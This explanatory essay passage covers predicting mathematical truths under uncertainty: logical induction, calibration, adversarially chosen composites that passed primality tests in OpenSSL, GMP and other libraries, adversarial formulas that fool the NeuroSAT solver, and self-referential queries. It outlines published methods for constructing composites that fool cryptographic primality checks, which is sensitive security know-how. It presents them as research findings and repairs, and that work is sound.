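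The two sequences are compatible because one uses the price on day 100 and the other uses the price on day 10^100. Similarly, the bettor's credence that 7614829 is prime changes with the amount of calculation. But we can't determine from the results whether day 100 is late enough for the price of this digit to be near 10 cents.

This table compares logical induction with calibration under an instance distribution D, where x₀ is the particular instance or sentence of interest.

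| | Calibration under D | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What the averages cover | Instances, weighted by their chance of being drawn from D | Sentences in a sequence, in order. Some theorems instead cover every price far enough along |
| Who chooses the instances | Whoever supplies D | Anyone with an algorithm that writes the nth sentence in time polynomial in n |
| Which logical relations hold | None, unless a violation also upsets calibration | All linear relations that a fast algorithm can list, in the limit |
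| What holds for x₀ at a finite time | Changing the answer moves total miscalibration by at most 2D(x₀), so almost any answer is possible if D(x₀) is tiny | Any price is possible on any given day |
| What holds for x₀ in the limit | Nothing further, because the predictor's answer doesn't change | The price approaches 1 if x₀ is provable, 0 if it is refutable and a figure strictly in between if it is neither |

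Logical induction is therefore stronger on the relations between sentences, and it applies to sequences that are not random samples. Calibration under D has the advantage that a tester can check it, at least approximately, with a sample of known size.

### Whether an unlimited wait makes the criterion useless

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly but which has influenced practical methods. The critics object that the criterion is too weak even as a theoretical standard.

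In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, an online discussion, the main critic, Rob, objects that exploitation distinguishes only between finite and infinite profit and doesn't measure how quickly the prices correct a mistake. He compares two ways to find where a continuous function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to move towards the answer. Another method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order and eventually comes as close as one likes. Both converge, so we can't choose between them on that basis alone.

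His objection is easier to assess with the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist. It lists all polynomial-time traders and considers only the first n on day n. For every whole number b, it runs a version of the kth trader that can't lose more than b dollars, and scales down its trades by a factor of 2^(k+b). It then adds up all these trades to form one combined trader, and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing in any world. Continuity ensures that such prices exist.

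Rob points out that if this algorithm stopped adding traders after some enormous number, it would lose all the guarantees in the paper, yet nobody would see a different price in their lifetime. So the guarantees can't be what makes the prices good or bad over any period that matters to us.

One defender replies that the same is true of Bayesian inference, where the speed of learning depends on the initial probability of the correct hypothesis. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, nobody can learn which is right before then. The defender also says that the construction gives something like a limit on the number of mistakes, as in online learning theory, and that a shortened list of traders would still protect against every trader on it.

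We can calculate such a limit for the 2016 algorithm. The combined trader never gains more than $1, and the components other than the one we are interested in can lose at most $2 between them, so that one can gain at most $3. Its trades are scaled down by 2^(k+b), so the unscaled trader can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the trader that sells the three outputs whenever their prices add up to $1.57 waits for each result before betting again. It can lose up to $1.43 on a bet, so a budget of b = 2 is enough. If this trader is first on the list, its total gains can't exceed $24, so it can make at most 42 bets at a profit of 57 cents each. If it is 100th, the limit is about 2.7 × 10^31 bets.

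This is a finite guarantee, but it is specific to the algorithm, because the criterion permits any finite number of mistakes. It also counts only the inputs on which the trader bets, and each result may take a very long time to arrive. Like a low Brier score, it limits the number of errors but not where they occur, so even if there are only 42 mistakes, the input we care about could be one of them.

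The calculation also supports Rob's complaint that the order of the traders is arbitrary. The defender suggests ordering them by the length of their programs, because we expect simple patterns to matter more. This seems sensible, but it adds an assumption about which patterns are common in mathematics. Choosing the order therefore does part of what choosing D does in the other approach.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements, and gives the same condition, which rules out unlimited profit at bounded risk. A usable bound for a single sentence can't be derived from that condition alone, because the condition is closed under finite perturbations.

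Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no obvious way to direct their algorithm to one question. Someone who wants a credence in Goldbach's conjecture can't make it concentrate on even numbers and primes. It works on whatever sentences the listed traders trade, including ones unrelated to the conjecture. Logical induction limits how much a trader can calculate each day, but like the theory Savage complained about, it gives someone with a single bet to make no way to tell which calculations are worth the effort.

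## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Someone making a single bet may also need to know who chose the question. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 numbers a 99% probability of being prime, and 990 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated on these numbers, and a number drawn at random has a 1% chance of being composite. But someone who knows which ten are composite can give the predictor one of those every time. An *adversarial query* is an instance picked by someone who knows the predictor and wants it to be wrong. The truth of such an instance doesn't depend on the predictor's answer, unlike in questions about the predictor itself.

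Primality tests receive adversarial inputs in practice because cryptography relies on primes. In a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two people agree on a secret key over a public channel, using large primes that may come from a server or a published standard. If one of these numbers is secretly composite, an eavesdropper who knows its factors may be able to work out the key. Software can guard against this by testing each number it receives, usually with the Miller–Rabin test.

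### How the Miller–Rabin test works

The test uses two facts about a prime n. If a is any whole number from 1 to n − 1, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Also, if the square of a number leaves a remainder of 1, the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1, which we can write as −1.

To test whether an odd number n is prime, we write n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd, and pick a *base* a at random from 1 to n − 1. We then compute a^d modulo n and square the result repeatedly to get the remainders of a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^(n−1). If n is prime, the last remainder is 1, so either the sequence starts at 1 or it reaches −1 just before it first reaches 1. If neither happens, n is composite.

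For n = 91 = 7 × 13, n − 1 = 2 × 45, so the test with base a depends only on the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91. Base 2 gives 57, which proves that 91 is composite. Base 10 gives −1, because 10^45 = 1,000^15 and 1,000 is one less than 11 × 91, so 91 passes with that base.

If n fails with even one base, it is composite, though the failure doesn't reveal its factors. A prime passes with every base, so the test can err only by passing a composite. Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that any odd composite passes with at most a quarter of the bases. If we run t rounds, each with a fresh random base, the probability that an odd composite passes them all is at most (1/4)^t. This bound holds for each fixed number without assuming a distribution over numbers, because only the bases are random.

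For most composites, the fraction of bases that pass is far below the limit of a quarter. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, use a formula for the exact number of passing bases. If n is the product of two different primes p and q, at least one of which leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, that number is 2g², where g is the largest odd number that divides both p − 1 and q − 1.

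| Number | Factors | g | Passing bases | Share of all bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 7 × 13 | 3 | 18 | 20% |
| 7614829 | 271 × 28,099 | 9 | 162 | 0.002% |
| 6969511 | 1,867 × 3,733 | 933 | 1,740,978 | 24.98% |

A single round would almost certainly show that 7614829, the number on the licence plate, is composite. A friend who knew that the bettor would run only one round could choose 6969511, which is much more likely to pass. Such a number is the product of two primes, 2x + 1 and 4x + 1, where x is odd. For 91, x is 3, and for 6969511 it is 933.

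### A random number that passes five rounds

Suppose we draw a random odd number of 1024 bits (about 308 digits) and it passes five rounds. A composite has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. This bound alone doesn't show that the number is prime with a probability of at least 99.9%, because the chance that a composite passes is different from the chance that a number that passed is composite.

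By the prime number theorem, about 0.28% of odd numbers of this size are prime. Out of a million draws, about 2,818 are prime, and all of these pass. Of the other 997,182, about 974 would pass if each had the highest chance that the quarter bound allows. Primes would then make up 2,818 of the 3,792 numbers that pass, so the quarter bound alone doesn't justify a credence above about 74%.

This calculation treats every composite as if it were as bad as 6969511. In *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993) considered a procedure that draws random odd k-bit numbers until one passes t rounds, and found upper limits on the probability that this number is composite. For one round, the probability is at most k² × 4^(2−√k). With k = 1024, this is 2^20 × 2^−60 = 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The limit is loose. At 600 bits, the formula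 gives about one in 100 million, while their more detailed calculation gives 2^−75. For five rounds at 1024 bits, another of their formulas gives less than 2^−120.

A later paper, *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, proved that the probability is at most (1/4)^t for numbers of every size and any number of rounds. The answer of 99.9% was therefore correct, but the proof depends on how rare the bad composites are, which doesn't follow from the quarter bound.

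Three different probabilities of error are involved once we include an adversary. The table gives them for five rounds on 1024-bit numbers.

| Source of the randomness | What stays fixed | What we can say |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs (and random bases) | The testing procedure | A number that passes is composite with a probability below 2^−120 |
| The test's own coin tosses | The number | Any given composite passes with a probability of at most 1/1,024 |
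| The adversary's choice of what to send | The test, which the adversary has studied | If the adversary sends only composites, every number that passes is composite |

The bad composites are extremely rare among random numbers. The chance of drawing a 1024-bit number of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), with both factors prime, is less than 2^−500, so in practice a test on random draws would never include one. But roughly 10^148 of them exist, and someone who looks for one by trying odd values of x can expect to find it after about 31,000 attempts.

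### Composites that software accepted as prime

Albrecht and colleagues examined the primality tests in more than a dozen cryptographic libraries. They worked out how each library chose its bases and number of rounds, then tried to construct composites that would pass.

| Library | Choice of bases | Composite | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | random, two rounds at this size | 2,048 bits | 1/16 |
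| GNU GMP | look random, but always the same for a given number | 1,024 bits | always, for up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP | values of x² + x + 41 | 2,960 bits | always, for up to 101 rounds |
| JSBN | random picks from the primes below 1,000 | 4,279 bits | always |
| Cryptlib | up to the first 100 primes | 2,329 bits | always |
| LibTomMath | up to the first 256 primes | 7,023 bits | always |

OpenSSL, the most widely used of these, documented an error rate below 2^−80, which was correct for random numbers. Because large random composites rarely pass, fewer rounds are enough for them, and OpenSSL's default was 27 rounds for numbers below 150 bits but only two from 1,300 bits upwards. But with fewer rounds, a composite chosen by an adversary is more likely to pass. The adversary's best composite below 150 bits passes with a probability of at most 2^−54, while one with 2,048 bits passes with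 a probability of 1/16. Albrecht and colleagues found no warning about this in the documentation.

An adversary with a 1/16 chance of passing the test will probably succeed if allowed enough attempts. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a server is malicious, and that an honest server always sends a prime. If a 2,048-bit number passes OpenSSL's two rounds on the first attempt, the chance that the server is malicious falls to about 0.06%. But some software might silently reject a bad number and accept another. A malicious server then has a 96% chance of getting a composite accepted within 50 attempts, so an acceptance within those attempts barely lowers the 1%. A single rejection proves that the server sent a composite, so software that rejects numbers silently also discards the best evidence that the server is malicious.

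Accepting a composite doesn't always break the encryption. OpenSSL's own check of Diffie–Hellman numbers requires both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and Albrecht and colleagues could not construct a useful attack that met both conditions. They did construct a set of numbers, including a 256-bit composite in place of a prime, that would pass a full check based on GMP's test with 15 rounds. When a composite turns up in real software, it can be hard to tell whether someone planted it. In 2016 the maintainers of socat, a tool for transferring data, announced that a 1024-bit number built into it was not prime. They had no record of how it was chosen and could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

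### Why fixed and predictable bases fail

The quarter bound guarantees that at least three quarters of all bases expose a given composite, but this proportion need not hold within a particular list of bases. JSBN chose its bases at random, but only from the 168 primes below 1,000. Some composites pass with all 168, so running more rounds does not expose them.

François Arnault had published a way to build these composites in 1995. One version multiplies three primes, with simple formulas giving the second and third from the first. The product passes with a given base if the first prime leaves one of certain remainders when divided by four times that base. The Chinese remainder theorem combines the conditions for all the bases on the list into one, and the attacker tries numbers that satisfy it as the first factor until all three factors are prime. A longer list makes the composite larger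 but doesn't prevent the attack.

GMP used a random number generator to draw bases from the full range, but it reset the generator to the same state before every test, so the bases depended only on the number under test. With fresh random bases, a composite that reaches the quarter bound would pass 15 rounds about once in a billion tests. With GMP's bases, about one in a billion of these composites passes every time. Anyone can run GMP, so an adversary can search for such a composite in private.

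A direct search would have required trying about 2^47 values of x. Albrecht and colleagues restricted x to a form that makes both factors more likely to be prime and guarantees that the product passes one of GMP's preliminary checks. This made each candidate about 50 times as likely to succeed. The search took 33,885 hours of processor time, or about 39 hours on the 872 cores they used. GMP's documentation recommended between 15 and 50 rounds and gave an error rate of (1/4)^t for t rounds, which is about one in a billion for 15 rounds, but the error rate for the number they found is 100%.

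### Repairs since 2018

A library can keep using Miller–Rabin if it chooses unpredictable bases from the full range and runs enough rounds for the worst case. Forty rounds reduce the chance of error for any composite to at most 2^−80, and 64 rounds to at most 2^−128. The extra rounds add little computation when the inputs are random, because nearly all random inputs are composite and fail in the first round.

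Albrecht and colleagues also recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round, using base 2, with a test based on Lucas sequences (relatives of the Fibonacci numbers). Nobody has found a composite that passes both parts, and a computer search has ruled out any below 2^64. But Carl Pomerance has argued informally that infinitely many exist, and any one of them would pass every time because the test involves no randomness. Confidence in Baillie–PSW rests on many people having failed to find a counterexample, whereas for 64 random rounds a proof covers every number.

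The strong Lucas test with random parameters was already known to have a worst-case error probability of at most 4/15 per round. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) gave the first average-case bound, which applies to random numbers.

Several libraries changed their code. Botan added a Lucas test and more rounds, WolfSSL moved to pseudorandom bases, and Bouncy Castle replaced its check of Diffie–Hellman numbers with a list of approved ones. At the time of publication, GMP, Mini-GMP and Cryptlib had not changed theirs. Catacomb switched to Baillie–PSW, even though its 32 rounds with random bases already limited its chance of error to 2^−64 for every number.

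OpenSSL's developers still did not consider adversaries in their first revision. Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, designed a test that takes only the number, so users have no settings to get wrong. It is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^−128 on every input, even one chosen by an adversary, yet it was 17% faster than OpenSSL's default on random odd 1024-bit numbers. The developers adopted the proposal for version 3.0.

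The problem lasted longer on smartcards. *Fooling primality tests on smartcards* (Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda, 2020) reports that eight of the nine smartcards tested did not check whether the numbers they received were prime, so they accepted even ordinary composites. The faulty code is often stored in memory that nobody can update. In *Verification of primes in /etc/ssh/moduli file*, a 2021 exchange about numbers used by the remote-login program OpenSSH, the developer Damien Miller wrote that he had assumed most libraries were fixed long before.

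### Small changes to a formula that fool NeuroSAT

Adversaries can also choose inputs for learned predictors, which have no equivalent of the quarter bound. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested NeuroSAT, the graph network trained on pairs of nearly identical formulas. They needed to know the right answer for each formula they altered, and they wanted to avoid running a slow solver to find it.

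If we know an assignment that satisfies a formula, we can add or remove literals and the formula will stay satisfiable, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. For example, (x₁ or not-x₂ or x₄) and (not-x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄) stays satisfiable as long as x₄ remains in both clauses, whatever we do to the other literals. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable if we remove literals from its clauses or add new clauses, because neither change makes it easier to satisfy.

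Geisler and colleagues used the network's weights to choose the changes. They treated each link between a literal and a clause as a number between 0 and 1, adjusted these numbers in the direction that most increased the network's error, and then converted the result back into an ordinary formula. The table shows how often the network was right. The last column is for a version trained for ten further rounds with altered formulas included.

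| Variables | Test formulas | Ordinary training | Training with altered formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | unchanged | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 | random changes | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| 10–40 | changes chosen to fool the network | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 | unchanged | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 | random changes | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| 50–100 | changes chosen to fool the network | 39.4% | 44.4% |

On satisfiable formulas, an adversary who altered two literals in every thousand could make the network wrong more than half the time. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Someone who tested the network only with random edits would wrongly conclude that small changes don't matter.

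Satisfiable formulas were much easier to attack than unsatisfiable ones. Moderate changes reduced accuracy to below 20% on satisfiable formulas, but only to slightly below 50% on unsatisfiable ones. This fits the observation that NeuroSAT mostly answers "satisfiable" when it has found a satisfying assignment, since an adversary can make an assignment harder to find but can't create one for an unsatisfiable formula. A user can detect a wrong "satisfiable" answer by asking for the assignment.

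An "unsatisfiable" answer, which has no such protection, was wrong about 22% of the time in Selsam and colleagues' tests. Suppose an adversary alters the satisfiable formulas so that the network gets 80% of them wrong but still gets about 96% of the unsatisfiable ones right. If the two kinds are equally common, about 45% of the formulas it calls unsatisfiable are satisfiable, so the answer is hardly evidence. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) notes that it is particularly hard for a learned solver to be sound, meaning that its "satisfiable" answers are always right, and complete, meaning that it recognises every satisfiable formula. Checking assignments makes a solver sound, but an adversary can still choose satisfiable formulas that it fails to recognise.

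Every altered formula is a legitimate 3-SAT-style problem with a definite answer, so a network that had really learned to determine satisfiability would get it right. The attacks may still be unrealistic, because Geisler and colleagues had access to the network's weights and a real adversary might not. The 89% figure also still applies to formulas drawn from the original generator. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the training data is partly to blame for the network's errors. Any fast method of generating formulas with known answers can produce only an easier subset of the problem, and a network may learn superficial signs that work only on that subset. Training on altered formulas helped by only about four or five percentage points against the attack.

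### Attacks that don't need the network's weights

Since then, researchers have found ways to choose difficult formulas without seeing a network's weights. Peltonen and Wattenhofer's three-variable pair defeats any network that only passes messages along the graph, because it must give both formulas the same answer. They also consider formulas in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in exactly three clauses. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is still NP-complete, but the network must give the same answer to all of them that have the same number of variables. If some formulas of that size are satisfiable and others aren't, training can't make the network right about all of them.

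Some solver networks set one variable at a time and process the formula again after each choice. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that this doesn't always break the symmetry. There are satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that such a network can't tell apart even after it has set a fixed fraction of the variables.

They also measured how often the limitation matters for formulas not designed to defeat a neural network. They took satisfiable formulas from the International SAT Competitions of 2020 to 2025, many of which come from scheduling, cryptography and hardware checking. The network must give the same value to literals it cannot distinguish, so they added this requirement to each formula and used a conventional solver to check whether it was still satisfiable. Only 234 of the 448 formulas were. For the other 214, no network of this kind can output a satisfying assignment in one pass,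 however well it is trained. For random 3-SAT formulas, three rounds of messages were usually enough to distinguish the literals.

Skenderi also found that how well networks performed on a collection of formulas correlated with the average curvature of the formulas' graphs, which is related to how severely information must squeeze through narrow links. Performance did not correlate with the average number of clauses per variable, the usual measure of difficulty. This suggests that an adversary could select formulas that networks handle badly by measuring their graphs, though a correlation across collections doesn't show that the method would work on individual formulas.

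### What randomness inside a predictor can restore

Random bases protect Miller–Rabin against every composite, and randomness might protect other predictors too. In 1977 Andrew Yao used John von Neumann's theory of games to show how to calculate the most it can achieve. If we have a finite collection of predictors and instances, and pick one of the predictors at random for each question, the lowest error rate we can guarantee on every instance equals the error rate of the best single predictor on the hardest distribution of instances.

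Each base in the Miller–Rabin test gives a separate predictor. For any distribution an adversary chooses over numbers of a given size, at least one base has an error rate of at most a quarter, so choosing bases at random can guarantee the same bound. JSBN used a collection of 168 predictors, and the hardest distribution for that collection contains only the one composite that all 168 get wrong. For message-passing networks, the hardest distribution could be an equal mixture of two formulas that the networks can't distinguish, one satisfiable and one not. Every network gives the same answer for both and is wrong half the time, so choosing at random among a thousand networks can't guarantee an error rate below one half.

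Attaching random labels to the literals would let a network tell the two formulas apart. It would still have to work out which one is satisfiable, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for every formula.

The guarantee also assumes that the adversary chooses the instance without knowing the random choices in advance. GMP's bases looked random but were predictable, so they failed this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee only limits the chance that a false instance is accepted. The fraction of accepted instances that are true still depends on who is sending them.

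Randomness can do more when we can disguise the question. Diffie–Hellman depends on the difficulty of recovering an exponent from a remainder. For example, the powers of 2 leave every remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11. Suppose we want the exponent that gives 9, and our predictor is right about every remainder except 9. We pick a random exponent from 1 to 10, say 3, and multiply 9 by 2³ to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 6. The predictor correctly says that 6 comes from 2⁹, so we subtract 3 and find that 9 comes from 2⁶. Whichever remainder we start with, the disguised one is equally likely to be any of the ten, so a predictor that is right about 90% of remainders gives us a 90% chance of finding the exponent for any of them. We can also check the answer and, if it is wrong, try again with another random exponent.

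No comparable disguise is known for 3-SAT. Renaming the variables at random, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout, doesn't change whether the formula is satisfiable. These changes could help a language model that is sensitive to the names. They make no difference to NeuroSAT, whose answer doesn't depend on the names, and F(7825) keeps its unusual structure. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved in 1993 that if an NP-complete problem had a disguise of this kind, with all the random questions chosen in advance, then a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory would be false.

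## Questions about the predictor itself

A *self-referential query* is an instance whose truth depends on the predictor's answer to it. The composites that GMP and OpenSSL accepted as prime were different, because they would have been composite whatever the software answered. Someone who wants the predictor to be wrong can write a self-referential query that makes any answer a bad one, so they don't have to search for an input it handles badly.

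### A program that reverses its own forecast

Let H be a predictor that reads a program's code and returns a probability that the program halts. We can build a program G that runs H on G's own code and then does the opposite. The difficult part is giving G its own code, because a program can't simply contain a complete copy of itself. The solution starts with a template that has a blank in it:

1. Let s be the text "____".
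2. Let t be the result of copying s into the blank in s.
3. Run H on t.
4. If the answer is at least 1/2, loop forever. Otherwise, halt.

G is this template with the template's own text copied into the blank. When G runs, s is the template, so step 2 copies the template into its own blank. The result is G's own code, and G runs H on it.

If H outputs 0.9, G loops forever and the error is 0.9. If H outputs 0.3, G halts and the error is 0.7. The smallest possible error is 1/2, which occurs when H outputs exactly 1/2.

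Whether G halts is still a fixed fact. Unlike the Antihydra question, which is hard for everyone, it is hard only for H. Anyone who has seen H return 0.9 and has read the four steps knows that G never halts. Another predictor could run H on G and report the opposite, although a new program could defeat that predictor in the same way.

Valmari's testers avoid being wrong by answering "I don't know". Suppose we change step 4 so that the program loops forever if the tester answers "halts", and halts after any other answer. A tester that is never wrong can't answer "halts" or "runs forever", since either answer would be false. It has to answer "I don't know", which makes the program halt. Anyone who trusts the tester therefore knows that the program halts, even though the tester can't give that answer.

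### How often such programs come up

Suppose each extra bit of code halves a program's weight in the instance distribution. If H is a trained model that takes up a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, then G, which contains all of H, has a weight of roughly 2^(−8,000,000,000). H's answer on G therefore has no noticeable effect on its calibration. A low Brier score e doesn't limit the error on G either, because the bound e/D(G) is far above 1.

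G can be much shorter if H is already installed on the computer and programs can call it by name. In a language where "me" stands for the program's own text, one line is enough:

`while predict(me) >= 0.5: pass`

These 30 characters take up 240 bits, which gives the program a weight of about 6 × 10^−73. Random bits would practically never produce it, but people don't write programs at random, and they can easily copy a line this short into other programs. Once H is installed, such programs could become a noticeable share of those people submit to it.

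Suppose these programs make up 1% of those H is scored on. H's squared error on each is at least 1/4, so its Brier score is at least 0.0025. H can still be calibrated overall. If it answers 1/2 on all of these programs, none of them halts, but it can also answer 1/2 on an equal number of other programs that all halt.

H can't be calibrated on the programs that reverse its answers. For a set of primes or formulas, a predictor can easily be calibrated by always answering with the frequency of truth. For these programs, that frequency is 0 if the constant answer is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. Varying the answers doesn't help, because programs that receive the same answer all behave the same way, so every group is off by at least 1/2. The usual method of achieving multicalibration also fails for this class, since it assumes that correcting the answers leaves the truth values unchanged.

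### Weather that depends on the forecast

Forecasters faced the same problem in the 1980s. In an example Dawid published in 1985, an event happens if and only if its forecast probability is below 1/2, so every forecast misses by at least 1/2. Vovk (2006) observes in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* that such a sequence looks computable and hence perfectly predictable, yet the forecasting algorithm is always wrong.

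Dawid had proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster, whose probabilities obey the axioms, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any such forecaster would actually be calibrated on every possible sequence, but did not rule it out. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none is. He let the chance of rain be f(x) whenever the forecast is x, where f(x) never equals x. One such function adds 1/2 to forecasts up to 1/2 and replaces any higher forecast x with 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and on 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.9. No forecast is correct, so the forecaster is wrong to be certain of being calibrated. The misses can be smaller than in Dawid's example, since it rains on 49% of the days with a forecast of 0.51.

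Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help if the forecaster uses a deterministic method. Foster and Hart point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018) that an opponent who knows the method can calculate each forecast in advance. GMP's predictable bases had the same weakness.

### Calibration by tossing coins

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. Nature can prevent calibration if the forecaster can't randomise, but a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring stated probabilities arbitrarily close to observed frequencies, whatever Nature picks.

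A later review by the same two authors, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011), gives a short proof based on von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any coins it tosses. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest point on a fine grid and be nearly calibrated. The theorem implies that the order of the announcements makes no difference when both sides can randomise. Some random forecasting method must therefore be nearly calibrated on average even if Nature knows the method.

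This argument doesn't give a practical method, but Foster and Hart (2021) describe a short one in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. The forecaster uses a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 and tracks each forecast's past error, which is the frequency of rain on the days it was used minus the forecast. If some forecast has an error of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, the error is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must change sign between two neighbouring forecasts. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with odds that make the weighted average of their past errors zero.

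For example, suppose it has rained on 46 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 47 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.5. The past errors are +0.06 and −0.03, so the forecaster picks 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. Today's error, the outcome minus the forecast, makes the record worse if it has the same sign as the past error. The last two columns show the product of today's error and the past error.

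| Forecast | Chance of picking it | Past error | Product if it rains | Product if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | +0.06 | +0.036 | −0.024 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | −0.03 | −0.015 | +0.015 |
| Average | | | +0.002 | +0.002 |

The average is the same tiny amount whether it rains or is sunny, so an adversary choosing the weather can't worsen the calibration. Foster and Hart prove that the long-run calibration error is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or 0.05 for this grid.

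The proof requires Nature to choose the weather before learning how the coin landed, though Nature may know the method, the full history and the odds of today's coin. If Nature could see the result first, it could send rain after a forecast of 0.4 and sun after 0.5. The average product would then rise from 0.002 to 0.022, and the past errors would grow towards +0.6 and −0.5.

Foster and Hart remark that achieving calibration only by balancing past errors is hardly forecasting at all. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can do it. The same method works for mathematics, as long as someone reveals each answer before asking the next question. A person who has never heard of satisfiability could be calibrated on a long list of 3-SAT formulas chosen by an adversary, so their calibration is no evidence about any formula on the list.

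Stricter tests don't solve the problem. The review describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, some randomized forecasting method nearly always passes without any knowledge of the weather.

Tossing coins doesn't make the individual forecasts accurate either. Suppose an adversary knows the probabilities the forecaster uses to choose each forecast, and makes it rain exactly when the average forecast for the day is below 1/2. The average misses by at least 1/2, so the expected squared error is at least 1/4 every day. The forecaster can stay calibrated by making forecasts close to 1/2, but these contain almost no information. A program can act as the adversary by running a coin-tossing version of H on every possible sequence of tosses, averaging the answers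 and applying the same rule to the average.

### Combining forecasts that are nearly equal

Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 49.99% separately from days with a forecast of 50.01%. Foster and Hart show that if we combine nearby forecasts, the forecaster no longer needs to randomize. Against Dawid's rule, the forecaster can say 50.01% on odd days, which all stay dry, and 49.99% on even days, when it always rains. Each group taken separately is off by just over 50 percentage points, but together the forecasts average 50% and it rains on half the days. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can achieve this *smooth calibration* against any opponent, even one who sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

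This is a weaker standard, but it may be all a user needs. Few people would take an umbrella at a 50.01% chance of rain and leave it at home at 49.99%. Dawid's rule makes a forecaster miscalibrated only because it reacts to a difference that small.

Vovk obtains a similar guarantee by restricting how people can bet against a forecaster. Before each forecast, a bettor announces how many shares they will buy at every possible price, with negative numbers for sales. The number must vary continuously with the price. The forecaster then sets the price, and each share pays $1 if the event happens. If the number is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price and no bet takes place. If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster sets the price at $1. If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster sets it at $0. The bettor can't profit in any of these cases, whether or not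 the event happens, so their wealth never grows.

If a bettor could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more, the forecaster would have no safe price. Under Dawid's rule, the bettor would make at least 50 cents on every forecast.

### Sentences about their own price

Logical inductors, whose prices no fast trader can exploit, also have to price sentences whose truth depends on those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. They prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. They call this property, which holds for any threshold strictly between $0 and $1, *paradox resistance*. Gödel's diagonal lemma produces such sentences by much the same substitution that gives G its own code.

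Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is 79 cents or less, and a smaller fraction of a share as the price rises from 79 cents to 80. Whenever the price is at most 79 cents, the sentence is true, so the trader makes at least 21 cents. If this happened infinitely often, the trader could exploit the market by waiting for each payment before betting again. Another trader could do the same by selling when the price is 81 cents or more, since the sentence is then false. Both arguments work for any margin around 80 cents, however narrow, so from some day on the price must stay within that margin.

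The price can stay so close to 80 cents only because trades must vary continuously with prices. A trader allowed to buy a full share at any price below 80 cents and sell a full share at 80 cents or above would make at least 20 cents on every sentence. No market could prevent this, so logical inductors wouldn't exist. A trader who shifts continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price, and the market can settle there.

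Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. A probability of 80% or more at that time would make the claim false, and a lower one would make it true. They suggest that your probability would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't tell which side of it the scanner would find.

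A price of 80 cents is good in the sense that, by recurring unbiasedness, the share of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again, and no efficient method can find an exploitable bias. But the 80% comes from the threshold we wrote into the sentences. If we had written 30% instead, the prices would approach 30 cents and the share of true sentences would repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 30%.

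The price doesn't settle whether any one of the sentences is true. The sentence for day n is true if the price that day is 79.999999 cents and false if it is 80.000001 cents. Traders can't exploit a difference that small, but anyone who later calculates the price to enough decimal places can tell which it is. As with other sentences, the price on any particular day could also be far off.

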